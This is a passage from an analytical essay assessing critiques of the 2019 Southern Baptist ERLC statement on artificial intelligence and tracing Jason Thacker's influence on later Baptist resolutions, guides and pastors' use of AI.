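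Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor who writes about technology, praised the ERLC for acting when his own denomination had voted down even a study of AI, but he thought the statement was short-sighted about jobs. In The Christian Post, he cited a McKinsey forecast that automation would cause 11 to 22 percent unemployment in the United States by 2030, and warned that an 11 percent fall in giving could close half of America's churches within a decade. The warning about closures is speculative, but his underlying point is sound, because Article 7 assures people who lose their jobs of their worth but does not help their churches prepare to support them or to pay a pastor.

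Benek also said the document lacked input from technologists. Swamidass was more careful, writing that it "often reads as if" nobody had consulted AI scientists and ethicists, and that almost none of the signatories had expertise in AI. The complaint is not literally true, because Parker, a machine-learning specialist, by his own account reviewed the statement before publication, and the ERLC says people from the technology field helped draft it. But one known review by a machine-learning specialist is not much consultation, and Parker has not said whether the drafters changed anything because of it. Two of his criticisms evidently applied to the final text.

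Bartlett answered differently in Mind Matters. He wrote that expertise in AI would have been nice, but that the signatories said "almost nothing about AI technology" and were restating what Christians have long believed about people and machines, which theologians did not need scientists' permission to do. Parker also praised the statement for "staying in its lane". This is a good defense against the charge of ignorance, but it also supports Brenner's point, because a statement that says less about AI can give less help to someone who works with it.

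A member of a Southern Baptist church, commenting in an online discussion of Swamidass's article *Evangelicals Take on Artificial Intelligence*, replaced "AI" in several articles of the ERLC's statement with metallurgy, electric motors and the internal combustion engine. The commenter found that the sentences worked about as well, and asked why the ERLC had singled out AI and whether the result would only alarm people. The substitution works for Article 2, which is about technology in general. It fails for Article 3, because people may be tempted to shift the blame for a medical decision onto AI, but not onto an electric motor.

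Thacker replied to his critics in his AI and Faith article without naming them. He said most of them criticized the document for not tackling every issue "head-on", which he attributed to the effort to keep it short. Some readers had questioned the articles on sexuality and the image of God. He answered that the drafters wanted a "more timeless" text, and had included sexuality and advanced general-purpose AI, though neither was pressing yet, so that Christians would have ways to think about them later. In response to those who found the document too narrow, he said this was "by design" because the drafters did not claim to speak for all evangelicals.

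Richard Mouw, the Fuller theologian who signed the statement, defended it along similar lines in an essay for BioLogos. Smeltzer quotes him praising it for "raising the right questions" and for urging Christians to "test the spirits", a biblical phrase for examining claims before believing them.

These replies answer some objections better than others. Brevity explains why the signatories left subjects out, but not why their wording on consent was so absolute. The defense of narrowness is only partly convincing. Swamidass had compared the statement unfavorably with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, an evangelical declaration adopted by 2,300 delegates from 150 countries. A Southern Baptist agency was entitled to publish something narrower, but it put the word "Evangelical" in the title. Mouw's defense is also odd, because Swamidass would have preferred a list of questions and the ERLC published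 a list of affirmations and denials.

Thacker's own book has drawn much less criticism. In his review for IACE, Stewart found its examples dated and thought it spent too much time on extreme, far-future cases. The first complaint would apply to almost any AI book from 2020, and the second is weaker because some of those cases now look less remote.

### A humanist's objections

No secular academic ethicist appears to have published a sustained response to Thacker or to the statement. The fullest secular attack is by Luis Granados, in The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve*. He ridicules the signatories as "pompous preachers" who apply a book written thousands of years before AI to a subject its writers could not have imagined. Tom Gilson, an evangelical editor, responded with ridicule of his own in *Atheist Aims Ridicule at 'Pompous' Evangelicals, Misses, Hits Self Instead* (2019). Both pieces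 are rude but contain real arguments.

Gilson has the better argument on neutrality. The signatories denied that the use of AI is morally neutral. Granados scoffed at this, then explained that the tool is neutral and that bias enters through "the human use of the tool". As Gilson pointed out, the signatories had been talking about use, so Granados had agreed with them. Granados was also wrong about consent. He took Article 8 to mean that he could never sell his personal data, even if he wanted to, but the signatories say only that consent is not enough to make every such deal ethical.

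Granados and Gilson are more evenly matched on work. The signatories say that people should not use AI to move toward "lives of pure leisure", even if society becomes rich enough to allow it. Granados read this as a command to "work, work, work". Gilson replied that the signatories define work to include the many ways in which people serve one another, so a retired woman who looks after her grandchildren is working. That definition makes the article much less harsh, but it still gives an unbeliever no reason to think that a life of leisure would be wrong.

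Granados's criticism was stronger on two omissions. He thought the signatories had ignored whether humans can find out how an AI system reaches its decisions, and who will own the technology. Gilson called the first a technical detail that a statement of principles could leave out. But the Rome Call lists transparency first among its six principles, so it is hardly too technical to include. On ownership, Gilson quoted a passage against using AI to put people "under the power of the state", but Granados had been asking about a small group of wealthy owners, whom a rule against state tyranny doesn't restrain.

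### Does religion belong in AI ethics?

The ridicule reflects a serious objection that scripture cannot justify rules for people who don't accept it. If a legislature wanted to ban sex robots because Article 6 rejects them, an atheist citizen could fairly ask for a reason that did not depend on a Christian doctrine of marriage.

Thacker's first defense is that the drafters were mainly writing for the church, and they don't need atheists to agree with them to tell Baptists what to believe. But he also wanted to join a conversation with people "of all faiths and no faith at all", and the signatories address governments in Article 11. They need a further argument for those audiences. Jay Richards offers part of one in Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed*. He writes that "prior metaphysical commitments" shape much of the debate over AI and that people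 rarely examine them, whereas the evangelical signatories state theirs openly. Someone who says that only consciousness matters, or only welfare, also starts from a belief that others reject.

Richards shows that religious people have as much right to speak as anyone else, but not that a law may rest on a religious reason alone. Believers can address this by offering both religious and secular reasons, as the Christian and Jewish signatories did in Rome. TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) adds that there are more than six billion people of faith and that Christian ideas of dignity have shaped important moral arguments in the West. The number of believers is a good reason to listen to them, but they disagree about a great deal, so it doesn't help a legislature decide which of them to follow. Swamidass, despite his criticism, also thought that scientists "shouldn't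 be the only ones with a say" in the future of AI.

The other serious objection is that trust in providence does not protect anyone from catastrophe. Granados called anyone who expects a "spirit in the sky" to prevent disaster a menace, and said that only thoughtful humans could keep AI a force for good. The stakes have risen since he wrote. In *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, Monte (2026) told Baptist readers that a researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than one in ten.

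The best reply is that Christians can trust God and still take precautions, that the signatories never offered providence as a substitute for them, and that the signatories agree with Granados about who has to do the work.

This reply leaves a difficulty, because the signatories also say that nothing people create will "supplant humanity" as the bearers of God's image. If that means only that no machine will take over humanity's status, it could be true however many people AI killed. If it means that God will not let AI wipe out the human race, then a believer should put the chance of extinction at zero, and would have less reason than Monte's researcher to spend money on preventing it. The signatories don't say which they mean, and Thacker does not seem to have clarified this since.

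## How much has he influenced churches?

Thacker's influence is clearest in what Southern Baptist institutions have written about AI since 2019. There is less evidence about his teaching, and no one has yet measured whether he has changed what congregations do.

### Official documents

Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* on 14 June 2023. It names the 2019 statement and quotes it twice, on carrying the gospel into the world and on the church's role in proclaiming human dignity.

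The 2023 resolution also borrows from the 2019 text without quotation marks. In the 2019 preamble, the signatories wanted to equip the church to "proactively engage the field of AI" rather than respond to problems "after they have already affected our communities". In 2023 the delegates resolved to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies" before they had "already affected our churches and communities". Both texts also say "God alone has the power to create life". Shared doctrine alone is unlikely to explain such similar wording, so whoever drafted the resolution must have been working from the 2019 text.

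The drafters also departed from the 2019 statement, whose signatories wrote mostly about how people use AI. The delegates in 2023 added that these tools are "designed with distinct values and purposes in mind", and that people often develop technology merely for profit, efficiency and productivity, and gravely harm human dignity in doing so. This partly answers Tripp Parker's complaint about sin in AI development. The change of emphasis in the Brentwood Statement had therefore begun three years earlier, in 2023.

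Who wrote the resolution is less clear. Baptist Press (2023) identified Thacker as a consultant to the SBC's Resolutions Committee, and he spoke at the committee's press conference after the vote. According to McWhorter's *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023), Brent Leatherwood, then president of the ERLC, credited the committee with "crafting" the text. But a file from the Baptist convention for Maryland and Delaware, Myer's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), has the same text under the heading "Resolutions by Keith Myer". Myer is a pastor in Salisbury, Maryland.

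The file also reports what happened to a motion that Myer made at the meeting, so someone compiled the file afterward and may have pasted in the final version. Perry (2023), in *2023 SBC*, reported that the committee received 23 proposed resolutions that year and brought nine to the delegates. Perhaps Myer proposed a resolution on AI and the committee rewrote it with Thacker's advice. That would explain all the evidence, but it is a guess, and nobody has said how much of the wording is Thacker's.

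The ERLC's guide *The Work of Our Hands* followed on 25 September 2025, according to *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons* (Foley, 2025). The ERLC reprinted the statement and the resolution at the back, and its research team worked through twelve situations that a pastor might face. The team advises pastors not to let AI replace their own sermon preparation, though they may consult it once they have studied the passage. It says a church may use AI to translate for immigrants, preferably with a native speaker checking the results, but should not use software that gathers information about visitors from outside sources. These are the practical steps that Smeltzer had found missing from the 2019 statement.

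The ERLC credits the guide only to its "research team". RaShan Frost, the director of research, signed the foreword, and Thacker's name appears only in the reading list, as the author of one of three recommended books. But the wording suggests a closer connection. The guide calls human community "messy, time consuming, inefficient, and difficult", yet beautiful. The Brentwood Statement, which Thacker drafted, calls ministry to real people "time consuming, messy, and difficult yet beautifully rewarding". The resolution, the guide and the Brentwood Statement also share a phrase about technology shaping how people see God, humanity and "the world around us". Either Thacker helped to write the earlier texts or he reused his colleagues' language. The first seems more likely, at least for the guide, because he was leading the ERLC's Research Institute in both 2023 and 2026.

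Thacker clearly had a part in the Brentwood Statement. Waggoner reports that Lifeway brought pastors, professors and representatives of SBC entities to its Tennessee headquarters on 10 April 2026 to work on it. Lifeway thanks the heads of the ERLC, the SBC's Executive Committee and all six SBC seminaries for their "cooperation and support". That is a weaker commitment than a signature, but six seminary presidents are unlikely to have lent their names to a text they disliked. This is the best evidence that Southern Baptist leaders turn to Thacker when they want something written about AI.

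The group said it was building on the 2019 and 2023 texts, but it addressed only ministry, leaving out war, policing and sexuality. It asked ministers to discuss any use of AI openly with fellow leaders and the congregation. It also changed the argument about privacy. Article 8 of the 2019 statement protected privacy "even in the pursuit of the common good", treating the common good as a possible threat to privacy. The 2026 drafters again called consent "requisite", but added that the Christian calling goes further and is "focused on the common good of others", which made the common good a reason to protect privacy. This moves the argument slightly toward the Rome Call's concern for the community, though the evidence is only one sentence.

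The most recent text comes from Alabama, where delegates to the state convention on 17 and 18 November 2026 adopted a resolution on AI, human dignity and stewardship without changes, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). Yaffee (2026), in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, quotes them as saying that God gave each person a "dignity, worth, and moral responsibility which no machine can possess or confer". This is close to the phrase "worth, dignity, and moral agency" in Article 1 of the 2019 statement.

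The Alabama delegates also raised a concern that the 2019 signatories had not. They urged elected leaders and developers to make sure development does not outpace people's ability "to understand, test, and govern these systems". They commended the state's governor, attorney general and legislature for protecting minors.

Neither Thacker nor the 2019 statement appears in Yaffee's long extracts or the newspaper's summary, and neither account names a drafter. The shared ideas could have come from any of the earlier Baptist texts or directly from Genesis. The Alabama case is therefore weak evidence of Thacker's influence.

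### Was the 2019 statement the first of its kind?

Southern Baptists have made several claims to have been first, and the claims have tended to grow. In late 2019 Thacker wrote for AI and Faith that the statement was the first set of guiding principles on the subject from a "Protestant Christian group". By 2025 the ERLC was calling it "the first faith-based statement on AI ethics", and Waggoner repeated this in 2026. The later claim is much broader because it covers Catholics, Jews, Muslims and everyone else, and neither the ERLC nor Waggoner offers evidence that anyone had checked it.

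The statement did come out before the Rome Call. The ERLC was also early among American Protestants, as the Presbyterian pastor Christopher Benek acknowledged. Christianity Today put "pioneering" in quotation marks. Its own description of the statement, "the most prominent consideration of the issue among American evangelicals", is more modest and easier to defend.

Sources disagree more sharply about the 2023 resolution. ERLC (2023) announced that the SBC was the first "national denomination" to pass a definitive statement on AI ethics. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) more cautiously wrote that the resolution "is believed to be the first" from a major denominational body. Baptist Press reported the broadest claim, that people believed it was the first official statement on AI from any faith group.

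That last version contradicts what the ERLC says about 2019, unless "official" means that a whole denomination voted. That definition would all but exclude the Catholic Church, which does not decide its teaching by a vote of delegates, though most people would call Pope Francis's 2020 address on AI official. The SBC may well have been the first large American denomination to vote on such a text, but nearly all the sources for this are Baptist.

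Even if the statement came first, it did not necessarily have influence. Thacker wrote in 2019 that some people hoped to use it as a starting point for their own documents, but he did not say who they were.

### Teaching and media

In the same article, Thacker said that the statement had received "over 80 mentions in major media outlets" in nine months. He didn't list them, so he is the only source for the number. Independent evidence confirms some coverage, including The Wall Street Journal's critical essay, the reports in Christianity Today and The Christian Post, and WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI*. Most of these outlets are Christian. These examples fall far short of 80, but other coverage may not have survived.

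His claim about universities has even weaker support. He wrote that he had "heard of" numerous professors, at religious and secular institutions, who required students to read the statement in courses on ethics, technology, theology and computer science. This was secondhand, and he named no professor or course. He also reported that employees of major technology companies had told the ERLC that the document prompted conversations on their teams. The only independent sign of academic use is Smeltzer's undergraduate thesis.

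Thacker's own teaching is better documented. He probably reaches congregations most directly through his post at the seminary, which trains pastors, because a student who takes his ethics course may preach to the same church for decades. Nobody appears to have studied what his former students do about AI.

Other Baptist institutions have asked for his help. The Pathway's *Thacker to Help Launch SBU's Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) announced that he would address the faculty and staff of Southwest Baptist University in Missouri on 12 August 2024, at the start of a year in which AI was an important theme there. He was scheduled to give a talk on following Jesus in a digital age and a session on handling generative AI in the classroom, each 45 minutes long. The university did not depend on Thacker alone, since Benny Fong, a member of its faculty, was already speaking at conferences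 on AI and teaching.

The ERLC has helped spread Thacker's work beyond the classroom. Martin's *ERLC Issues Urgent Call to Biden Regarding Religious Liberty and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the ERLC's technology project was planning a resource kit for churches and two books, one by Thacker and one he was editing. The book by Thacker, *Following Jesus in the Digital Age*, was on his publication list by 2024.

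Some evangelical writers outside the SBC's institutions cite him or the statement. The essay at Christ Over All cites him, although its footnote calls him James. Balint-Feudvarski (2023), writing in the Croatian evangelical journal *Kairos*, proposed the 2019 statement as a framework for further thought and action on AI, and listed an explainer he wrote for the ERLC in 2018. These few citations show that evangelicals who look for his work can find it, even in Croatia, but they don't show that most evangelicals know it.

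### What pastors do with AI

The best figures on AI use in churches come from Lifeway Research, which surveyed Protestant pastors and churchgoers in the United States. The Baptist Paper published Lifeway's report in *Pastors, churchgoers hold mixed view of AI and its use* (2026) on 26 April, and Waggoner gives the main results in the release that accompanied the Brentwood Statement. Ten percent of pastors said they used AI regularly and 32 percent were experimenting with it. Another 18 percent were waiting for better examples of how it could help them, 18 percent were intentionally avoiding it and 20 percent were ignoring it. Almost all had some concerns about using it in their work.

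Among churchgoers, 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28 percent were not and 11 percent were unsure. Waggoner does not give the sample size or survey dates, so small differences between these groups should not carry much weight.

These figures can't show that Thacker has had any effect. Lifeway published them before it released the Brentwood Statement, and churchgoers' worries helped prompt that text. The survey covered Protestants, but its results do not separate Southern Baptists from Methodists or Lutherans, or pastors who had read the 2019 statement from those who had not.

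The categories are also too broad to measure his influence. Thacker told Waggoner that he wanted churches to "critically engage these tools, not uncritically embrace nor reject them". The 32 percent who are experimenting could include a pastor who tries a translation tool and has a native speaker check it, which fits his advice, and one who asks a chatbot for Sunday's sermon and reads it aloud, which goes against it.

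The only figure relevant to Thacker's hopes is the 20 percent of Protestant pastors who were ignoring AI. The 2019 signatories wanted churches to engage with the technology before it affected them, and seven years later these pastors had not begun. That doesn't count against Thacker personally, since most of them may belong to churches he was never trying to reach. A better test would be to ask Southern Baptist pastors whether they had read any of these texts, then compare how readers and non-readers prepare sermons or handle members' data. Even then, the pastors who read a statement on AI ethics might already have been more careful.

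### How much of this is due to Thacker?

Much of what these documents have in common is older than Thacker's work. Christians of nearly every tradition teach that God made human beings in his image, and Catholic officials reached almost the same conclusion about AI and dignity in *Antiqua et Nova*. Kristen Ferguson, the vice chair of the 2023 Resolutions Committee, told Baptist Press that the committee wanted to show that "Baptists already have a lot of doctrine" that applied to AI. She said the committee acted when it did because generative AI had become so popular over the previous six months, which suggests that the timing of the resolution had more to do with ChatGPT than with Thacker.

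A resolution is also supposed to reflect existing opinion. David Sons, the committee's chairman, said in Baptist Press' *Sons to lead 2023 Committee on Resolutions* (2023) that the process works best when a resolution represents "the broadest swath of Southern Baptist opinion". If the committee succeeded, the delegates voted for what they already believed, so their vote is poor evidence that anyone had persuaded them.

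Thacker's influence is also hard to separate from his employer's. The ERLC's president from 1988 to 2013 wrote in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that ERLC staff worked very closely with the Resolutions Committee every year. Someone from the ERLC would therefore probably have advised the committee in 2023 even if Thacker had not worked there. The former president also noted that resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist person or entity, though he considered them a serious sign of consensus.

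The resolution probably matters more to the ERLC than to any congregation. Leatherwood said it would become the cornerstone of the commission's advocacy on AI, and Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, described it as a guide for church leaders and "their government lobbyists". A lobbyist who speaks for the convention needs a position it has approved, while a local church can ignore the resolution without consequence.

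Pastors would want advice about AI even if Thacker had never written about it. In August 2026, for example, Oklahoma Baptists released a podcast episode for ministry leaders, Baptist Messenger's *Messenger Insight 26.15* (2026). Without Thacker, Southern Baptists would almost certainly still have declared by now that people, unlike machines, bear God's image. But he started early, when most of them considered AI a distant problem, so the 2023 committee had a text to quote. His influence on the wording is therefore much easier to establish than any influence on the beliefs behind it.
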